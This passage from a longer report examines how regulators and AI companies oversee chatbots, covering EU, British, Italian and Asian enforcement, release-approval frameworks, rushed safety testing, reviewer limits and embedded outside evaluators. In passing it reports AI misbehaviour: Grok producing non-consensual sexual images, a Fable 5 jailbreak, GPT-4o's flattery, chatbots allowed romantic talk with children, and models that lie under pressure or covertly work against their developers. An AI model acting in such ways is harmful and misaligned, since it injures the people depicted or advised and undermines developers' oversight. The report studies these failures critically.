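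Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam predicted in August that corrective orders would outnumber large fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security. By late November there had been neither, and the Commission was still collecting information. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, asked for the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to develop its own means of checking developers' claims, since the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

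Four months is not long for a new regulator, and it would be strange to recall a model before reading its developer's answers. But the letter identifies a real weakness, because the AI Office can't easily justify an order that contradicts a claim about a model's safety if it can't test the claim.

American states lack a comparable power to recall a model. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require developers to publish safety policies, follow them and report incidents, with financial penalties if they don't. Illinois' SB 315 concerns audits, in which outsiders check whether a company has kept its promises. An audit can reveal that a developer skipped its own tests, but someone still needs the authority to act on the finding. The White House accord of September 2026 also relies on outside auditors, as well as internal controls. Six companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but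 it is voluntary, so no court can enforce it.

States can still use older laws not written for AI. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, which Bonta called "entirely foreseeable". The state relies on its public nuisance and unfair business practice laws. It wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). At least eight other states were already suing over ChatGPT itself, alleging among other things that it gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged paranoia.

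Such general laws cover failures that fall outside the definition of a critical safety incident. A judge's order would also bind OpenAI, which the White House accord does not, but the state must first prove its case. OpenAI replied that California had singled it out for a problem found at every major AI laboratory. That complaint is fair, but it is a weak defence if the practices were unlawful.

### Ofcom's investigation of X

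The images of undressed people that Grok posted on X around New Year 2026 gave regulators an unusually clear case, because the failure was public and the pictures were illegal in many countries. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, two days after X warned users against making illegal content. It opened a formal investigation on 12 January and sent legally binding requests for information the following week.

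Ofcom's investigation concerned X as a social network. Britain's Online Safety Act requires such services to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering it, and remove it quickly once they know about it. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) gives the maximum fine as £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment and advertising companies to withdraw their services from a site, or internet providers to block it.

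On 3 February, Ofcom (2026) explained why it could not treat Grok's own app and website in the same way. The Act covers services where users encounter one another's content, search services, and services that publish pornography. It doesn't cover a chatbot if users interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography. Even when the Act does cover a chatbot, it covers an image made without an internet search only if the image is pornographic or users can share it with one another through the service.

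Ofcom could therefore investigate a picture when Grok posted it on X but not when someone made the same picture in the Grok app. For pornographic images, the Act required the app to check users' ages, which protects children from seeing the images but does not protect the woman pictured. Ofcom said it was considering an investigation of the app's age checks but could not investigate the app over the creation of illegal images. A separate law that took effect on 6 February made it a crime to create such images or ask for them. Britain's data protection regulator also opened an investigation into whether X and xAI had used people's personal data lawfully.

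Ofcom narrowed its case on 14 October. While gathering evidence, it had found that some accounts could, only under specific conditions, see pornography on X without proving that their owners were adults. This fault had little to do with the reports about Grok. After X fixed it, Ofcom dropped the part of the case about X's duties to protect children, without deciding whether X had broken them. It kept investigating whether X had protected people in Britain from illegal content. It had not yet issued a provisional finding, which X would have the right to answer before a final decision. Ofcom promised another update before the end of the year.

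More had changed on the Grok app, where Ofcom's powers were weaker. Ofcom reported in its October update that, after talks with the regulator, the company had blocked people from using the app to generate or view images of real people in revealing clothing. Further talks led the company to block pornographic images for users in Britain and to stop its companion chatbots, such as Ani, from having sexually explicit conversations with those users.

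Ofcom deserves some credit for this, but it is hard to say how much. Ofcom says the block on revealing images began around the time it opened its investigation in January, when other governments and the press were also putting pressure on xAI. At the end of that month, Reuters' reporters were still getting sexualised images from Grok for most of their requests, so the block either didn't work well or covered too little. The later restrictions on pornography are better evidence of Ofcom's influence, because they apply to British users and match a duty that the Act imposes.

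### The Commission's case on Grok

The European Commission opened its own case against X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026), a scholar who has studied X's risk reports, points out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that X had produced three annual reports, none of which assessed Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X or closely related to it.

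Her evidence seems strong, because anyone can check whether a report mentions Grok. It is less clear that leaving Grok out broke the law, since X could argue that another company's chatbot was not part of its service. That argument looks weak for the Grok account, because it replied to users' posts on X and the images spread there, though the argument might hold for the separate app.

The Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December, more than ten months after opening the case. Such a wait is normal under the Digital Services Act. Also on 3 December, the Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta over fraudulent advertisements, in a case it had opened in April 2024, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules*. Meta could then inspect the evidence and reply. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* counts 20 preliminary findings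 under the law but only three companies fined.

X was one of the three, and the Commission fined it €120 million in December 2025 after a two-year investigation into its blue checkmarks and other matters. X challenged the fine in court with the support of the US government, according to Boston 25 News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission did not approve X's compliance plan until July 2026.

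Lawmakers dealt with the images more directly. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of children, or of anyone without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover. The Commission should now find it easier to prove that a system produces such images than that a company assessed its risks badly. But the ban came 11 months after the images, and the Commission was still collecting comments on draft guidelines for applying it.

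### Blocks and suspensions

Other governments acted on Grok within days. Indonesia blocked it on 10 January 2026, Malaysia on 11 January, and the Philippines later that week. The first two blocks came before X announced on 14 January that Grok would no longer undress people in photographs. All three countries restored access by early February, after the company promised safeguards.

These blocks were crude because they also cut off people who used Grok for homework or translation. Like X's own restrictions by country, they were easy to evade. But they put pressure on the company while it was still deciding what to do. Their influence can't be separated from that of the European investigations, since everything happened within about a week.

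Italy had suspended ChatGPT, a much more popular chatbot, three years earlier. On 30 March 2023 its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Ten days before, a fault had exposed some users' payment details and the titles of their conversations. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training its models on personal data and no age check to keep out young children. European data protection law allowed the Garante to impose the restriction immediately, while it continued investigating.

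OpenAI itself blocked ChatGPT in Italy within a day of the order's publication. Service returned on 28 April, after OpenAI added information about how it used data, a way to object to that use, and a question about the user's age. These changes were modest, and a child could easily lie about being 18, but the Garante obtained them in about four weeks. It did not finish its investigation until December 2024, when it fined OpenAI €15 million. OpenAI challenged the fine in court.

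The Garante acted even faster against the Chinese company DeepSeek after the release of R1. On 28 January 2025, it sent DeepSeek questions about personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January, the Garante ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores.

The Garante's order against DeepSeek was harder to enforce than its order against OpenAI, which had cooperated. Removing an app from a store prevents new downloads but doesn't delete it from people's phones. Anyone in Italy could also run their own copy of DeepSeek's open-weight R1 model without sending data to China. Doing so would address most of the Garante's privacy concerns, but not another authority's objections to the model's answers.

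### Speed and evidence

The table shows how much time passed between a failure and an order or block that took effect. Where there was no single failure, the time is counted from the first official step. The table leaves out demands for information.

| Case | Starting point | Order or block | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 in the United States | White House hears of the jailbreak, 11 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | 1 day |
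| DeepSeek in Italy | Garante's questions, 28 January 2025 | 30 January 2025 | 2 days |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Data leak, 20 March 2023 | 30 March 2023 | 10 days |
| Grok in Indonesia | Undressed images, late December 2025 | 10 January 2026 | About 2 weeks |
| OpenAI's agents in California | Attack disclosed, 21 July 2026 | None when the state sued on 16 November 2026 | Nearly 4 months so far |
| Grok on X in Britain | Undressed images, late December 2025 | None by 14 October 2026 | Over 9 months so far |
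| Grok on X in the EU | Undressed images, late December 2025 | None by 3 December 2026 | About 11 months so far |

In the four fast cases, the authority could act before hearing the company's full defence, and it had to decide a fairly simple question, such as whether to allow access. Ofcom and the Commission have to show that X's systems for assessing and reducing risk were inadequate, which requires internal documents and leaves much more to argue about.

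The fast orders also had weaker justifications. The US letter about Fable 5, for instance, did not explain why its restrictions were necessary. A regulator that must publish its provisional findings and consider a reply is more likely to find such a weakness before it takes a service away from millions of people. Its decision is also more likely to survive in court. The Commission gives this as a reason for its caution, and says it is more interested in improving services than in imposing fines.

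A careful procedure doesn't protect anyone while it is under way. X curbed the AI-generated images of undressed people without waiting for an order from Ofcom or the European Commission. If it had refused, people in Britain and the EU might have waited most of a year for a binding order.

A rough calculation shows how much this depends on what the company would do without an order. Suppose an authority can suspend a feature for 30 days while it examines the evidence. If the complaint is wrong, the suspension costs users some amount for each of those 30 days. If the complaint is right, leaving the feature on does the same amount of harm each day until someone corrects it. With p as the chance that the complaint is right and D as the number of days until a correction would otherwise come, the suspension is worthwhile on average if:

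p × D > (1 − p) × 30, or p > 30 / (D + 30)

If the company would do nothing until a final decision after 300 days, the suspension is worthwhile when the complaint has at least a 9 per cent chance of being right. If the company would correct the fault itself in 14 days, the chance has to be above 68 per cent. The complaint about Grok was almost certainly right, because the images were public, so a short suspension of image editing would have met even the higher threshold. With Fable 5, the seriousness of the fault was disputed, and the order had no fixed end.

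The Digital Services Act lets the European Commission order interim measures in urgent cases, based on an initial finding that a platform has probably broken the rules. Ofcom can ask a court for an interim order, but the court may grant it only to prevent significant harm, and Ofcom doesn't expect to make such requests routinely because blocking a site would restrict freedom of expression. That is a good reason not to block the whole of X, where people mostly read and write ordinary posts, but a much weaker reason to leave a single image-editing feature running. However, the orders Ofcom can seek from a court are aimed at payments, advertising and access to the whole site.

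Regulators could also save time by acting before a feature goes live. The Online Safety Act requires a service to assess the risks of a significant change before introducing it. In October 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into whether Meta had done this properly for Instagram Instants, a feature for sharing content that disappears after viewing. Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom Investigation Puts Pre-launch Risk Assessments In The Spotlight* (2026) stresses that Ofcom has not found a breach. The duty doesn't require Ofcom's approval before a launch, so a company can introduce a feature after a poor assessment and argue about the assessment afterwards.

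## Promised oversight and the review that takes place

Authorities mostly act after a chatbot has caused trouble, so the company that built it decides whether to release it. In 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish a framework for deciding when a model is too dangerous to develop or release, and 11 others have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. These frameworks describe who must approve what, but deal mainly with catastrophes.

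### Who approves a release

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders examines whether a model's safeguards reduce the risk of severe harm enough. It can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protections, but the company's leadership, which is also responsible for revenue, makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees major releases and can delay one until safety concerns are resolved, according to an update on OpenAI's voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025).

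Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has also required a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that conclusions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which leaves open who decides whether the group sees a particular case.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rules out deploying a model with "High" capability, meaning one that could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. OpenAI had earlier promised not to release any model above "medium risk". Fortune (2025) reports that under the new version it would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Experts were divided over the changes. The clause about rivals is hard to defend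 as a safety measure, because if every company may match the riskiest model on the market, the least careful company sets the standard for all. OpenAI was preparing another version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Anthropic has loosened its rules too. It originally promised to pause development if it couldn't have adequate safeguards ready in time. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under earlier versions, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decisions on safeguards. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company, request outside reviews of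 the company's risk reports. The Trust must also approve the reviewers.

Google, Meta and xAI were less specific in the frameworks they published in 2025. Google DeepMind's September framework calls for a safety case before the launch of a model that has reached a dangerous level of capability. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the risks are acceptable, and an internal governance body judges it. Meta's February framework leaves the decision to senior leaders. In its August framework, xAI planned to make one person responsible for each major risk and allowed for a temporary shutdown while engineers look for a narrower fix. xAI also set a generous limit on dishonesty, under which a model passes if it lies less than half the time on MASK, a test that puts models under pressure to lie.

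After launch, developers rely on monitoring. OpenAI now monitors its frontier models in most settings where employees or customers use them. It has also built a "Control Room" that can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The Control Room does not cover ChatGPT, where the GPT-4o rollback took about a day. In June 2026 Anthropic was setting up a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. In the month before launch, it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards by taking staff from other teams.

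### What the frameworks leave out

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* concerns catastrophic risks, and the firm thresholds in OpenAI's framework concern severe harm. A separate document that OpenAI (2026) published to meet Californian and European rules covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A chatbot that misstates the minimum wage or praises a foolish business plan doesn't clearly fall into any of these categories. Manipulation is the closest, but the European code of practice addresses large-scale or high-stakes manipulation, and a model can flatter people without any such aim.

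Companies do review everyday behaviour, but less formally. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI acknowledged that this review had been "less robust and formalized" than its review of the safety risks it tracks. It promised to let bad behaviour block a launch but set no firm threshold for doing so.

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which covers everyday behaviour, around five values, including honesty and care. OpenAI admitted that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new text, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. The Model Spec is therefore a target for training, and OpenAI can still sell a model that does not fully meet it.

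### The test in India

In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft and OpenAI had set up to review their most powerful models before release. The New York Times reported the test in June 2024, citing Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had heard about it from others. Microsoft first denied that the test had involved GPT-4, then confirmed that it had run a small trial with an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed it beforehand.

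In *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman, the journalist Keach Hagey adds that a member of OpenAI's board learned of the test from an employee while leaving a long board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it.

The trial was small, and there is no public evidence that it hurt anyone. But the safety board could not do its main job because nobody asked it to. A committee that depends on staff to bring it cases has no power over the cases they leave out. A company could prevent this by configuring its servers to run only models with a recorded approval, though someone would still be able to make exceptions.

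### Testing against a deadline

Complaints about rushed testing at OpenAI go back at least to GPT-4o's launch in May 2024. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week, and that staff had received invitations to the launch party before the tests were finished. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

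In April 2025, the Financial Times similarly reported that some testers had only days to assess a new OpenAI model, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into the work. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made evaluation more efficient and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well.

Both can be true, and a simple model shows how much depends on the size of the gain in efficiency. Suppose a fault is equally likely to turn up on any day of testing and takes 60 days to find on average. Then:

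chance of finding it within t days = 1 − e^(−t/60)

Six months of testing would find the fault 95 per cent of the time, and one week 11 per cent. If automation made testers five times as fast, they could do 35 days' work in a week, and the chance would rise to 44 per cent. Testing would have to become about 26 times as fast for one week to match six months. Automation probably achieves that for questions a program can mark, but it helps less with faults that nobody has thought of yet.

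Outside testers worked under the same pressure. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, said in April 2025 that it had tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, OpenAI said that assessors had received early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates. Early versions give testers more time but may differ from the model the public gets.

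The complaint also appears in lawsuits. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. They alleged that it had compressed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into a week to launch before a Google event. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death. California's suit over the Hugging Face attack accuses OpenAI of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Both sets of allegations come from people trying to win a case, but the Post and the Financial Times had heard much the same from people with no claim for damages, including some OpenAI staff.

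### Rules that permitted the fault

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document called *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*. The document, more than 200 pages long, set out which chatbot answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's products. The rules permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children but prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed the chatbots to produce false information about public figures if the answer acknowledged that it was untrue.

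Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved these standards. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman called the examples erroneous and contrary to company policy, and conceded that enforcement had been inconsistent. According to the document, acceptable answers were not necessarily ideal ones.

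The passage is hard to describe as inconsistent with policy, since so many departments approved it and the people who applied it used it as their policy. The problem also appeared in practice. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal had reported that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual role-play with test accounts registered to minors. Meta called those tests manufactured and unrepresentative.

An outsider exposed the fault by reading the rule. More reviewers would not have helped, because a conscientious reviewer following the rule would have marked a romantic answer to a child as acceptable. More time would not have helped either, since the standards had already gone through several departments. The case is a good argument for publishing such rules in full, as OpenAI does with its Model Spec, even though a company can publish admirable principles and train its raters on something else.

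### Why a reviewer may add little

Ben Green, a researcher who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee such systems. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argued that people mostly can't do what these policies ask, because they defer to the algorithm when it is wrong and overrule it when it is right. He thought the policies could also do harm, since having a person oversee a faulty system makes it look safe and lets its makers blame that person. Green wanted agencies to show that their proposed oversight works before adopting an algorithm, and to submit that evidence to public review.

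Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested it in a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to check its output. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. One group's advice was sound throughout, while the other's contained errors that the researchers had planted in three cases. The first group scored about 85 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and the second about 73 per cent.

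The trial was small, and because it compared bad advice with good advice, it doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better with no advice. But the doctors were working in their own field, soon after a course on this risk. A rater who has to judge answers about law, medicine and cookery in one afternoon is in a weaker position.

Whether a reviewer improves matters also depends on how good the system already is. Suppose it is wrong in a share e of cases, and a reviewer corrects a share c of its wrong answers but spoils a share f of its right ones. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

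e × c > (1 − e) × f

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of a chatbot's wrong answers. If the chatbot is wrong 20 per cent of the time, the reviewer can spoil up to 12.5 per cent of the right answers without lowering overall accuracy. If it is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the limit is about 0.5 per cent. So as chatbots improve, a casual reviewer comes to do more harm than good on ordinary questions, unless the remaining errors are much worse than the ones the reviewer introduces.

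This fits the results of 106 experiments combined by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. But where people alone were better than the AI alone, the combination beat both.

One field study is more encouraging still. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania whose staff used a computer-generated risk score to decide which calls to investigate. A technical fault made the system show wrong scores for some cases. The staff followed the wrong scores less often than the right ones, even though overriding a recommendation could require a supervisor's approval. They had the caller's own account of what was happening, which the computer lacked.

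That may be the most useful finding for chatbots. GPT-4o's testers knew its earlier versions and noticed something the users' ratings did not show, and the Tumbler Ridge reviewers had read the user's conversations. Neither group had the authority to act on what it saw.

### The people who do the daily reviewing

Contract raters do much of the routine judging, scoring answers against written guidelines. In September 2025 the Guardian reported that GlobalLogic, a contractor, had built up a group of nearly 2,000 people to rate and correct the output of Google's AI products. Some of them said the time allowed for a task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15 within months, and that they had to judge subjects they knew little about. Google replied that the ratings are one of many signals it uses to measure its systems and don't directly affect its models. If so, a rater can give a dangerous answer a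 low score, but correcting the problem depends on someone else noticing that score and acting on it.

That same month, xAI dismissed at least 500 of the roughly 1,500 annotators who helped train Grok, according to Business Insider. The company said it was shifting from general annotators to specialists. A specialist in medicine is likely to judge medical answers better, but a smaller group of generalists is less likely to come across an odd failure outside any specialty.

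Trust and safety staff are employees or contractors who deal with abuse of a service. They can usually ban an account, but in harder cases, such as Tumbler Ridge, they only recommend what to do. Meta has moved some of this work to software. NPR reported in May 2025 that the company planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its assessments of the privacy and safety risks of new features. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle novel and complex ones. This requires Meta to sort cases correctly at the start, when the least is known about them.

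On-call engineers have the most immediate power, since they can restore an old prompt or disable an account in the middle of the night. The public knows least about them because companies rarely publish how many are on duty, what they may do without approval, or how often they have done it.

### Grades from outside

For the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of December 2025, a panel of experts assessed eight AI developers on 35 indicators in six areas, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D.

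Google DeepMind had objected that the previous edition of the index did not take all of the company's safety work into account. The objection is fair, because the index relies largely on what companies publish or choose to tell the graders, though a company can remedy this by publishing more. The grades also depend on the graders' judgement. The Institute wants AI development to slow down, and a panel with other priorities might care less about plans for controlling superhuman AI and more about bad medical advice.

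Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index is narrower and leaves less to opinion. It scores companies on 100 disclosure items, some of them small. According to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, one point depends on whether a company names the program it uses to collect web pages and explains how website owners can block it. In December 2025 the average score was about 40, with IBM at 95 and xAI at 14.

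A company could run a chatbot recklessly and still score well on that index if it disclosed its practices. Neither index can show what happens when a tester objects just before a launch. A D grade is still informative, because a company with good procedures loses little by describing them.

### What stays behind closed doors

Outside reviewers have sometimes seen more than the public, and their reports give some idea of how much is missing. METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that covers AI systems doing AI research. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR read five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, along with a draft of the company's internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

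Even reviewers with special access can miss things. When the non-profits METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI first planned to give them two days on site. They ended up spending six days there over three trips, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last trip, after pointing out gaps. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that OpenAI redacted non-public information from their write-up. The researchers praised the access they eventually got, but admitted that worry about deterring companies from inviting outsiders had influenced what they wrote and removed.

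The outside researchers also had too much material for people to read, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote in a post quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

### Evaluators inside the companies

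On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, so they can follow a model through training, see how staff handle a warning, and ask people questions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that checking only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, hopes to do such work, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But its argument on this point is hard to dispute, because the attack happened before release.

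By mid-November both companies had made agreements, on very different terms.

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Narrow scope; Anthropic must approve publication |
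| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Four months; talks mainly with pre-approved employees |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce | OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks; no publication about models used only internally |
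| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is close to what Amodei promised. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's access had begun. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

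Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over whole reports.

Anthropic's partnership with Accenture, the consulting company, is easier to criticise. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies already run a joint business group and that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluations. Accenture therefore has a lot to lose if it reports harshly on Anthropic. Many evaluators have called for a rule against such ties, but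 non-profits with no other business have few staff and would need funding to hire more.

OpenAI's pilots fall well short of Altman's pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the group's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access, but Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refuses. Transluce takes no payment, and its full findings go to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a release. Reporting to that committee may matter more than anything the public gets to read.

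Apollo's six evaluators can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. According to an NPR report copied on Head Topics, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

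Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators, since nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them, but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. That conclusion seems right. He also thought Goodfire's part looked like contract work for OpenAI, which is a fair description because OpenAI is the main audience for the research.

Staff also have to feel able to speak. In October OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to talk. OpenAI disputed this account. A board member found out about the test in India when an employee stopped them in the corridor.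 Whoever is right about the firings, an employee who has heard about them may be less willing to approach an evaluator that way.

For users of an ordinary chatbot, what these assessments examine matters as much as how much access the assessors get. OpenAI's pilots focus on models in training and in use by its own staff, and aim to find AI systems that work against their makers. Someone studying covert sabotage would have had little reason to check whether GPT-4o was too complimentary. Transluce's work comes closest to covering that kind of problem, because it is checking how well OpenAI's tests detect manipulation and deception. METR's broader access at Anthropic could in principle extend to how the company handles complaints about Claude.

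The published terms let evaluators report their findings but not hold back a launch. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may achieve little if companies give its findings little weight in their decisions. The White House accord, which Google, Meta and xAI also signed, doesn't specify how outside reviews should work. Transluce's staff were due to start at OpenAI in early December. After the pilot, the two organisations plan to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have yet to settle its terms.
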